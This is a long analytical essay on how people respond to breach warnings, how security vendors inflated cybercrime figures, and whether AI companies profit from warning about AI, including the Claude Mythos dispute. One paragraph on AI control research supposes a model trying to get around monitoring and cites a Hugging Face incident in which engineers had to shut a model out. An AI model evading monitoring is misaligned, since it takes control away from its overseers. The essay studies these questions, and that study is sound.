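People who keep using a service after a data breach may come to accept it because leaving is difficult. In at least one case, this explanation fits better than indifference or resignation. *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* (Sabherwal, 2026) describes how Facebook users reacted after learning that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data. At first, they trusted Facebook less and felt more violated than other users did, but the difference had largely disappeared within six months. Follow-up analyses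 suggested that Facebook had not regained their confidence, and that they had stayed because leaving would have been difficult and their attitudes had shifted to match their behavior.

Some reactions may be weak from the start. Schlackl and Pethig (2024), in *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?*, told 32 Americans about an invented breach at their own mobile phone company and told another 34 nothing. The first group had a somewhat worse attitude to the company, but the groups did not clearly differ on eight other measures, including trust and the wish to switch companies. With groups that small, the study could have missed a modest effect.

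### How many people are resigned

Mayer and colleagues also asked people why they hadn't acted. The reasons in the 314 answers included lack of concern (25 percent), thinking the step was unnecessary (16 percent), having no account to protect (10 percent), forgetting (9 percent), and resignation (8 percent).

That figure is probably too low, because the categories overlap. One person explained that breaches were too frequent, and dealing with them too slow, to spend effort on "something that will happen no matter what I do". Mayer and colleagues counted this as a complaint about inconvenience, but it also clearly expresses resignation. Some people who say they don't care may have stopped caring because they felt helpless. Even if the true share were double, it would still be well below the share who weren't concerned.

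Nora Draper and Joseph Turow (2019) gave the name "digital resignation" to what people feel when they want to control what companies know about them but believe they can't. They argued that companies encourage the feeling, for example by writing privacy policies that nobody can follow. In an earlier American survey by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58 percent agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. This is much higher than 8 percent, partly because the two studies asked about different things. A person can accept that marketers will collect their data and still change a stolen password.

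The resigned answers in Mayer's study often mix a true belief with a false one. One participant wrote that the leak had already happened and "nothing I would do would change that". The participant was right about the leak, but a new password would still stop a thief from using the old one. Telling people that harm is inevitable could easily strengthen this confusion, because it doesn't separate the breach from its consequences.

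Falahati, Lapointe and Rivard (2025), in *Investigating User Inaction in Post-Breach Situations*, propose that victims fail to act because they don't know about the breach, choose to ignore it, or feel powerless. Only the last reason is resignation, and each calls for a different response. The researchers have not yet tested this model.

People may ignore breach notices more from confusion than from hopelessness. *The Silent Epidemic*, from Temple's Translational Research Center, summarises a dissertation by Phoebe Bryant. In her survey of 99 American adults, those with the highest security awareness were more likely to dismiss breach notices. In a Pew survey of 4,272 people, most kinds of breach were unrelated to how much control people felt they had over their data, though victims of social media hacking felt they had less. Bryant concludes that people ignore notices mainly because they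 are unsure what would help, but this is an interpretation, since the surveys show only correlations.

Being harmed doesn't seem to make people give up, either. *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market* (2022) compares how identity theft victims and people whose data had been in an earlier breach responded to the Equifax breach. The identity theft victims placed fewer new credit freezes than the other group in the quarter of the announcement, but more from the second quarter onwards. Spending months clearing up a fraud teaches a person that the harm is real, and perhaps also which steps help, so it is quite different from hearing at a conference that everybody gets hacked.

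### How to test an inevitability message

None of these studies isolates the effect of telling people that harm is inevitable. The breach victims in the studies had heard many messages over many years, and there is no matching group who never heard "not if but when". The experiments with the spyware email and the breached passwords varied the threat or the advice, but they didn't compare a probable harm with a certain one.

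An employer with enough staff could run the missing experiment. It would send four groups of participants emails about stolen passwords, differing in only two ways. Half the emails would warn that criminals may get one of your passwords, and half that they will, whatever you do. Within each half, some emails would include instructions for setting up two-step login and some would not. A fifth group would receive no email until the experiment was over.

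Straight after reading the email, participants would say how likely a theft was, whether they could prevent it and whether they could limit the damage. Login records would then show who had switched on two-step login after a week and after six months. If presenting the theft as certain made people resigned, they should feel less able to do anything about it, and fewer of them should switch on two-step login. If it made them prepare, the emails with instructions should work better when the theft sounded certain.

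The experiment would have to be large. If one wording led 27 percent of people to act and the other 22 percent, roughly the gap that Zou and colleagues found between some of their messages, researchers would need about 1,150 people for each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A pilot with 95 people, like Schlackl and Pethig's, would probably miss it.

### Inevitability in AI warnings

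Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes extinction certain only on a condition. One can write the reasoning as a product:

- Chance of extinction = chance that someone builds it × chance of extinction if they do

Suppose two readers both think there is a 90 percent chance that someone will build superintelligence, and a 95 percent chance that it would cause extinction if built. Both then put the chance of extinction at about 86 percent. The first believes a treaty would cut the chance of anyone building it to 20 percent, and so the chance of extinction to 19 percent, which gives her an excellent reason to campaign. The second thinks some country would cheat, so a treaty would only cut the chance of anyone building it to 85 percent and the chance of extinction to about 81 percent. He may well feel that the case is hopeless.

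The title therefore works as an inevitability message only for people who already think someone will build the thing. For everyone else it offers a remedy, which is not to build it. But it rules out the other remedy, making the technology safe. Yudkowsky and Soares intend this, since they think today's methods can't make it safe. A safety researcher who finds the argument convincing has reason to leave the laboratory and campaign for a halt, while one who thinks the second figure is nearer 10 percent has reason to stay and try to lower it.

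Probabilities such as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent leave room for action because they don't present harm as certain. But a single figure doesn't show how much anybody could reduce the risk. A forecaster who says 20 percent might mean 20 percent if governments do nothing, or might already be assuming that they will step in. Two figures would be more useful, for example 20 percent if companies carry on as they are and 5 percent under a treaty. The Harvard event survey covered only the first case, asking about extinction if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

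#### The claim that nobody can stop the race

The claim most like "not if but when" is that nobody can stop the race to build more capable AI. Some people make it with enthusiasm and others with dread. They argue that any company or country that stops will fall behind a rival that doesn't, that no government can be sure what its rivals are doing, and that the rewards are too great to give up. The laboratories' decision to carry on after the 2023 pause letter supports this argument.

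There are good reasons for doubt, though. Companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres full of specialised chips that few manufacturers can make, and governments could count and inspect both. Forecasts about such races have also been wrong before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because most governments joined the 1968 treaty to limit their spread. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI system, unlike a bomb, may earn its owner billions.

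Telling people that harm from AI is inevitable can also cause that harm, which isn't true of hacking. Criminals don't attack a hospital because its managers expect an attack. But if the leaders of each AI company believe that their rivals will never slow down, each has a reason to go faster, which confirms the rivals' belief. This is why it matters that Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slowdown in September 2026. Their endorsements don't prove that any of them will slow down first, but they weaken the excuse that nobody else would.

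"AI control", a field that Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research helped found in 2023, is an AI version of "assume breach". Its researchers design monitoring and restrictions on the assumption that a model may be trying to get around them. This suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where engineers could shut the model out and repair the damage. It isn't enough to protect against extinction, because nobody could recover afterwards, so defenders have to stop an incident before it gets that far.

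### Evidence of fatalism about AI

People can be frightened of a catastrophe without being fatalistic about it. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent if governments do nothing and 10 percent if they agree on a treaty thinks action would greatly reduce the danger. Someone who answers 60 and 58 is fatalistic, because they think a treaty would barely help. Pollsters who ask only how likely extinction is can't tell these two people apart.

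Experiments on AI in politics and government come closer because they measure people's sense of control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), reading about officials using AI for routine tasks with clear benefits made participants trust the government more, but also made them feel that people were losing control. The study looked at three parts of that feeling: whether people become dependent on AI, whether they can challenge it, and whether they can judge its work. Similar questions could help measure resignation about AI in general.

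*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that people who learned that campaigns use AI to deceive voters felt less control over their own lives than people who hadn't been told. They were also more likely to want AI development and use stopped altogether, and they favoured stricter oversight of AI in elections, which suggests that feeling powerless didn't make them passive. In one comparison group that hadn't been given the information, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats already supported a ban.

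The participants hadn't heard that deception was unavoidable, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to that message. It also concerns what they wanted somebody else to do, not what they would do themselves.

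## How security companies shaped the warnings

Security companies have supplied many of the facts and figures behind security warnings. Dmitri Alperovitch may well have believed his claim about two types of company, but his employer, McAfee, stood to gain customers if others believed it too.

Vendor capture is a state in which those who sell a product or its remedy decide which dangers the public hears about and what advice it gets. In computer security it works as a chain. Security companies collect much of the data, either through software on their customers' machines or by paying for surveys. They publish the results. Officials and journalists repeat them, often because they have nothing better to quote. Businesses and government agencies then buy more protection, which pays for the next report. Nobody in the chain has to lie. (AI companies that warn about AI are in an odder position,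 because they sell the thing they warn about.)

### The trillion-dollar estimate

In 2008 McAfee commissioned a study of how the recession was affecting data theft and put one of its public relations officials, Sal Viveros, in charge. According to a ProPublica investigation (Maass and Rajagopalan, 2012), a marketing company surveyed about 1,000 technology executives around the world, and researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report. The report said that the average company had lost $4.6 million worth of intellectual property that year.

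McAfee released the report at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2009. The news release added a figure that appeared nowhere in the report: companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion. Viveros explained that people kept asking for a total, so a group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales officials worked one out:

- Total loss = average loss per surveyed company × number of similar companies

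Losses of a trillion dollars would require about 217,000 companies to lose $4.6 million each, as those in the survey did. Purdue University's *Survey suggests economy could lead to cybercrime increase* (2009), published two months later, gives the number surveyed as only about 800 and doesn't mention the trillion-dollar figure.

Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw the figure in a draft of the news release a few days before the launch and raised concerns. She later said she had almost certainly called it unsupportable, while Viveros said Purdue had never told McAfee this. Her Purdue colleague Eugene Spafford was "really kind of appalled" when he saw the figure in the news. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor whom the report listed as a contributor, called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

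In May 2009 President Obama said in his first major speech on cybersecurity that criminals had stolen intellectual property "worth up to $1 trillion", although McAfee had given that figure as a minimum. The White House review behind the speech cited the news release in a footnote. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, said she had trusted the number because it seemed to come from Purdue. General Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, was still using it in July 2012, when he urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity law. The main sponsors of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 had also quoted it.

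Alexander also said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, a figure he attributed to the antivirus company Symantec. Maass and Rajagopalan tried to find its source. A researcher on Symantec's report traced it to a paper that cited a 2003 speech by the FBI director. The FBI said it had not developed the number and referred them to a Justice Department document, which cited the US Trade Representative. That office said the figure came from industry and pointed to a Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

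### Why loss surveys overshoot

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft had already explained why such totals are unreliable. Their example is a survey that asks 1,000 people in a country of 200 million what they lost to identity theft. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

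Underreporting doesn't cancel this out, because reported losses can't go below zero but have no upper limit. Someone who forgets a $500 loss lowers the total by only $100 million. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two of the nearly 5,000 answers in its identity theft survey, because one didn't describe identity theft and the other didn't match the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

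The paper's title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, which is impossible if there are equal numbers of each. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim a great many partners. Researchers can detect this exaggeration by comparing the men's answers with the women's. They have no such check for cybercrime, and because it is rare, false answers distort the results more. If 1 percent of people have been victims and another 1 percent falsely claim to have been, half the reported cases could be false.

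McAfee's figure, which Florêncio and Herley did not discuss, was just as sensitive to a single wrong answer. If one executive had overstated a company's loss by $100 million, the worldwide total would have risen by more than $20 billion.

The trillion-dollar estimate had no sound basis, but that doesn't mean it was too high. Nick Akerman, a lawyer who contributed to McAfee's report, called the problem enormous and thought it impossible to measure in dollars. The owner of a copied blueprint may never notice the theft, because the original is still there, and the thief may never sell anything made from it.

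### What careful measurement found

In February 2011, a report for the Cabinet Office by Detica, part of the defence contractor BAE, estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, about 1.8 percent of GDP. It attributed £21 billion of that to losses by companies. So few experts believed the estimate that the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of academics, including Ross Anderson, to set out what was known about the cost of cybercrime.

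*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separated old crimes that had moved online from new ones, and counted criminals' earnings, victims' losses and spending on defence separately. Tax and welfare fraud cost the typical citizen a few hundred pounds a year, payment card fraud and similar frauds a few pounds, and new computer crimes tens of pence. For the new crimes, defence and indirect losses together might cost ten times what the criminals earned. The operators of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 made about $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion to keep spam out.

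*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the exercise with most of the same researchers. By then, about half of all property crime took place online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, and the new computer crimes still cost the typical citizen only tens of cents. That last estimate may now be too low because it predates the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack.

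In a talk about both studies, Clayton (2020), a co-author, contrasted 10 cents of cybercrime per person with about $100 of spending on defence. Much of that spending also protects people against payment fraud, which costs far more than 10 cents, so it is less absurd than the contrast makes it look. Losses may also be low because defences work, since spam would presumably earn more if nobody filtered it.

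The researchers' argument about which defences to buy is stronger. They found that a small number of gangs were behind many incidents, and recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. A company selling antivirus software is unlikely to give that advice. Police can't always catch the criminals, though, and the researchers complained that Russia had not cooperated enough for the spammers to be arrested.

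### Mythical numbers

A bad estimate can last for years if nobody has a reason to correct it. The economist Peter Reuter, who studied statistics on illegal drugs, argued that "mythical numbers" spread when one group benefits from a high figure and no group benefits from a low or accurate one. Florêncio, Herley and Shostack (2014), in *FUD*, applied this argument to computer security, where many people gain by exaggerating dangers and few gain by understating them.

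Reuter's conditions don't fit perfectly, because some victims want low figures. Companies hide break-ins to keep their customers' confidence. Anderson and colleagues suspected that British banks' reported fraud losses had fallen after 2008 partly because banks were shifting losses onto shops and cardholders. Microsoft, where Florêncio and his co-authors worked, also had some reason to play down cybercrime, since so much of it exploited Windows. But those who want low figures mostly keep quiet, so the high figures circulate unchallenged.

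Pressure on the figures has continued to come mainly from the security industry. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a new estimate that McAfee had paid for, putting American losses at $100 billion a year (CSIS, 2013). According to *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime* (Morgan, 2020), McAfee cut its worldwide figure from $1 trillion to $300 billion after criticism. Steve Morgan thought the original trillion had been "on the money". He edits *Cybercrime Magazine*, which later forecast the $8 trillion that nobody could check.

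Florêncio and colleagues argued that exaggeration makes it harder to compare dangers. If one danger is inflated tenfold and another a thousandfold, the first looks trivial, and a manager dividing a budget between them will probably divide it badly. Inflated figures also discourage people from collecting good data, because careful measurement is expensive and few people will pay for it, or take much interest in the result, if they think they already know the answer. For example, many organisations made staff change their passwords every 90 days as good practice before anyone had properly tested whether this reduced harm.

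Florêncio and colleagues wrote an opinion article and did not measure how much money FUD had wasted. That would be hard to measure without knowing the true size of each danger, and FUD makes that information harder to get.

### Victims who can't pay

On 1 October 2018 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that spyware called Pegasus had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. It linked the attack to the Saudi government. The next day Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist who had been planning a campaign with Abdulaziz over WhatsApp, was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul.

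A security company would have had little commercial reason to look for that infection. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, argue that companies publish reports on hackers mainly as advertising. By explaining a sophisticated attack on one ministry, a company shows other ministries that its staff are skilled enough to protect them. Activists and journalists can't afford the service, so reports of attacks on them are poor advertising.

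To test this, they collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018 on targeted attacks. Companies published 629 of them and independent research groups published 71.

| Company reports | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about attacks on civil society | 22 | 3.5% |
| Gave such attacks secondary attention | 30 | 4.8% |
| Mentioned them in passing | 30 | 4.8% |
| Did not mention them | 547 | 87.0% |

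Only eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware like Pegasus against particular targets. Companies named a government behind an attack on civil society in 40 cases, and in 35 of them it was China, Russia or Iran. These are America's main rivals, and most of the companies are based in North America. The independent groups attributed more such attacks to other governments, including Ethiopia's and Mexico's, than to those three.

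A low share doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how many attacks there were. The independent reports can't settle the question, since groups like the Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs, look for attacks on activists. Better evidence comes from cases where a company knew whom the hackers were targeting. In one 2016 campaign by APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, the security company SecureWorks found that 36 percent of the targets were activists, journalists and similar people. Of 57 company reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned such targets and two made them the main subject. In another case, Trend Micro listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the traces of a hacking group, but told readers the group was interested in government, healthcare, transport and high technology.

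Advertising may not be the only explanation. Companies mostly see what happens on their customers' networks, so their reports would be lopsided even if they weren't trying to impress anyone. Maschmeyer and colleagues say that their data can't establish the cause, and describe the companies as guilty of omission. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, defended the companies in Cybersecurity Dive, saying that if society thinks the reporting is insufficient, taxpayers should fund public bodies to fill the gap. But governments are often the attackers, as they were in Abdulaziz's case, and activists have good reason not to want a state's protection.

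### The charge of threat inflation

Political scientists call it "threat inflation" when powerful people try to create more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, Brito and Watkins (2011) accused American officials, contractors and journalists of inflating the threat of cyberattacks, and compared their warnings with the case for invading Iraq in 2003. In both cases, they argued, officials relied on secret evidence, newspapers printed it on the word of anonymous sources, and politicians then quoted the newspapers.

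Brito and Watkins examined the public evidence. A CSIS commission had warned in 2008 that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day, and one official put the number at 360 million. Brito and Watkins answered that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked, so the number of probes doesn't show how many break-ins there were. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's bestseller *Cyber War* (2010) linked a 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States to a computer worm and one in Brazil to hackers. Investigators had attributed the first to overgrown trees, among other causes, and the second to soot on the power lines.

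Warnings about cyberattacks spread in the same way as the trillion-dollar figure. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, was a vice president at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that foreign hackers could black out American cities. He repeated the warning in an article in the *Washington Post*. Two senators then opened an article promoting their cybersecurity bill with his claim that the United States would lose a cyberwar.

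But officials were a bigger source of the rhetoric than contractors, and Lawson and Middleton's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* showed that they did the most to keep that phrase in use. Some of them may have wanted bigger budgets, but others probably just believed what they said. The critics aren't neutral either. Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally opposes regulation, and the warnings they attacked were arguments for regulating internet providers and power companies. The centre also published Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, which uses earlier wars and disasters to argue that cyber-doom scenarios are unrealistic.

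Commentators have since applied the phrase to the theft of US government personnel records, discovered in 2015, and to the SolarWinds spying campaign of 2020. Valeriano, a political scientist, objects that neither caused anything like the death and destruction the comparison implies.

### What the alarm got right

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that someone whose doorknob is rattled thousands of times a day lives in a bad neighbourhood. It accepted that hackers hadn't caused the 2003 blackout, but argued that a failure that can happen by accident can also be caused on purpose. It conceded that big defence contractors had rushed into security for the money, but noted that researchers had been discussing the same dangers long before.

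Later events partly supported both sides. Hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015, but the attack did not lead people to loot shops for food, unlike the one Clarke and Knake imagined in the United States.

Security companies also found many of the real attacks. In 2010 Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, became the first known malicious software to damage physical equipment. Most of the public evidence about it came from company reports. Brito and Watkins praised this as the kind of evidence officials should offer, because anyone with the skill could examine the code. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike revealed the Russian break-in at the Democratic National Committee. Maschmeyer himself calls companies' reports a "great and rich source of information".

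Fear probably helped raise budgets too, though real attacks seem to have done more than speeches. The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 failed despite the trillion-dollar estimate of cybercrime losses and Panetta's warning about derailed trains. In early 2016, months after the theft of federal personnel records became public, Obama asked Congress for $19 billion for cybersecurity, about a third more than the year before. Two cases can't show whether attacks mattered more, and a larger budget is useful only if it is spent on the right things.

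### Exaggeration and who paid

If security companies had published only accurate figures, Obama would not have quoted the trillion-dollar estimate, and Alexander would have needed a better argument. But the companies would still have left dissidents out of their reports, because they were writing for customers who could pay. They would also have given the same advice, because they would still have had products to sell. Symantec, for example, told readers of its cybercrime report, "Don't get angry. Get Norton", which is its own antivirus software.

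If nobody had sold security and only officials had issued warnings, they would probably still have talked about Pearl Harbor, and attention would still have gone to power stations. According to C4ISRNET, James Lewis of CSIS, the think tank whose commission Brito and Watkins had criticised, said after 2016 that the country had built a "cyber Maginot line" around its infrastructure and that opponents had easily bypassed it. Exaggeration can therefore misdirect a country's defences even when it comes from people with nothing to sell.

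Anderson and colleagues report that published counts of phishing sites, attackers and types of malicious software were persistently too high, which helped persuade some police forces that the problem was too large and scattered for them to tackle. This resignation left the public to rely on the products that security companies were selling, although arresting a few gangs might have protected more people.

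Security companies' choices about which victims and remedies to emphasize have probably done more lasting harm than the false totals. Critics discredited McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate within three years, and the company eventually lowered it. No company had a similar reason to start paying for detectives or protecting activists' phones.

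## Whether AI companies benefit from AI warnings

McAfee sold protection against viruses that other people had written, whereas an AI company that warns about AI is warning about its own product. Many critics think these warnings still help the company, even if they seem unlikely to attract customers, because calling its technology dangerous also tells investors how powerful it is.

Critics tend to make three claims at once: that warnings raise sales or valuations, that they lead governments to write rules that favor leading companies, and that company money and staff shape what safety groups say. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A warning can be correct even if it is good for business.

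### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He complained mainly about critics who believe a company's claim that its product will change everything, add that the change will be terrible, and so convince their readers that the product is enormously powerful. Vice later applied the idea to AI in a podcast, remarking that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes Vinsel's related complaint that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study newly hyped inventions instead of whatever is hurting people now.

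Other writers now use the word for something companies do. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Jones's executives profit from this, unlike the critics Vinsel describes, who gain nothing and may be sincere. Jones objects that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger offered no evidence for their warnings of extinction, and that journalists repeated the percentages without asking for any. Jones takes the danger of AI-built bioweapons seriously and fears that exaggerated predictions will make the public doubt it. Paris Marx, a technology critic and host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, also treats talk of AI doom as promotion.

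Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He accepts that the risks may be real. But he thinks investors in the most valuable companies in history want the most powerful technology in history, and an AI that could wipe out civilisation sounds capable of office tasks such as answering emails.

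Those last words make the argument hard to refute. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but on Serazio's account it would advertise AI even if he meant every word. To test Serazio's claim, we would need to know whether anyone bought or invested more because of a warning.

### The Claude Mythos dispute

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and said it would not release the model to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Selected organisations could use it to find flaws in their own systems first, under a programme that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as an effort to secure critical software. The organisations included Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase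 and the security company CrowdStrike.

Sam Altman called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing". He had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic. He had also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and OpenAI had warned about misuse when it held back GPT-2.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reported two other objections. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everybody, since it had been having frequent outages and limiting customers at busy times. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought the model solved the wrong problem. He said companies already have "a pile" of known flaws that they don't fix, and more than 99 percent of those Mythos had found were still unpatched. That percentage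 is weaker evidence for his point than it seems, because Anthropic published it when many software owners had had little time to fix the flaws.

#### What the tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and tested it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found it a step up from earlier models, whose cyber abilities were already improving quickly. Some of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. According to UC Today, Mythos completed more than 85 percent of the apprentice-level challenges, about the same as other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It completed 73 percent of the expert-level ones, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety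 Institute*.

Mythos stood out more in long attacks. In a simulation called "The Last Ones", the attacker must take 32 steps to steal data from an invented company's network. AISI reported that, in a later round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the gap between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

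These simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts inside them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks by itself. The tests therefore supported Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous when used by skilled people, but not the idea that anyone could use it to easily break into a bank's network.

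Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. That weakens any suggestion that only Anthropic could build such a model. But it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, since it could equally mean that people should have worried more about GPT-5.5.

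#### What happened next

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by 2 June, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. A week later, Anthropic released a stronger model, Mythos 5. On 6 October it opened a wider programme to security professionals who could show they qualified. In November it offered the general public Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards.

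Like McAfee's trillion-dollar loss estimate, the figure of 10,000 flaws comes from a company with something to sell. However, each flaw is in a particular program whose owner can inspect it, whereas nobody could inspect the losses in McAfee's total. For example, Mythos found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and has since been patched.

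The warning about Mythos was therefore largely accurate and also excellent publicity. Altman's remark describes the warning's effect on the market but doesn't address whether the warning was true. Andreessen's suspicion is harder to assess. Keeping a popular product off the market normally costs a company money, which would be evidence that the company is sincere, but it costs much less if the company couldn't have met the demand. Only Anthropic's records of its computing capacity could show whether it could have.

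### Do warnings raise sales or valuations?

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that AI companies with better reputations for safety will probably find it easier to attract customers and talented staff. This is a reasonable guess about incentives rather than a measured effect. A company could also try to build such a reputation without mentioning extinction.

Customers have trouble checking such a reputation. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting ordinary improvements in ability as improvements in safety. They tested dozens of models on general abilities, such as mathematics and reading, and combined each model's results into one number. They then checked whether models with higher numbers also ranked higher on safety tests.

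Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety tests rose with a model's general ability. On MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match what people prefer, the correlation with general ability was 79 percent, close to the 82 percent between SAT and ACT math scores. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on such a test, and announce progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing. The study used models that are now old, and it showed that safetywashing was possible, not how often companies did it. Customers should give more credit for scores that do not rise automatically with ability.

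Warnings seem to be poor advertising to the general public, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were unmoved by those leaders' fears. Serazio has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The companies' paid advertising shows people doing things like organising a book club, rather than warning of catastrophe, which counts somewhat against his argument, at least for consumers.

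Investors might react differently. One could write a simple version of their reasoning as:

- Value of the company = chance that its technology becomes extremely powerful × profits if it does × chance that governments let it collect them

Suppose an AI company's possible profits are worth $5 trillion. An investor who sees a 20 percent chance that the technology becomes powerful, and a 90 percent chance that the law would then let the company collect those profits, would value it at $0.9 trillion. A warning from the company's own researchers persuades her that the technology is more likely to become powerful, but also more likely to face strict laws. If she now puts the two chances at 30 and 70 percent, her valuation rises to $1.05 trillion. If the second chance falls to 50 percent instead, her valuation drops to $0.75 trillion. On this reasoning, warnings are good for business as long as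 investors don't expect governments to do much about them.

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 fits this picture but doesn't confirm it. The company raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported, and its value reached roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading. Coxon had resigned ten weeks earlier with a warning that was reported around the world, so talk of extinction plainly hadn't frightened investors away. They may have bought for other reasons, such as the company's products. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, became one of the world's most valuable companies while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised predictions of doom.

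Researchers could now test the claim directly by collecting the exact times of warnings by Anthropic's staff and checking whether its share price rose in the following hours relative to those of similar companies. They would need to separate warnings that revealed a new AI ability from those that only repeated a fear, since investors might care only about the first kind.

### Do warnings produce rules that suit the companies?

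Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a good law that a company lobbied for is not capture, and neither is a bad law that a government wrote without industry influence.

The economist George Stigler popularised the idea of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. In the classic case, established companies support expensive rules because newcomers can't afford to comply. Critics suspect AI companies of seeking a similar advantage. If frightened legislators required a licence that took a hundred lawyers to obtain, OpenAI could get one but a start-up couldn't. Tenbarge thinks the companies' apocalyptic claims serve partly to influence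 regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that legislators who act in haste against a perceived technological threat may expose the public to capture.

#### What companies have lobbied for

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, not to strict rules that shut out competitors. Most also thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider. Public warnings could well influence which problems policymakers consider, though the interviews don't show that they did.

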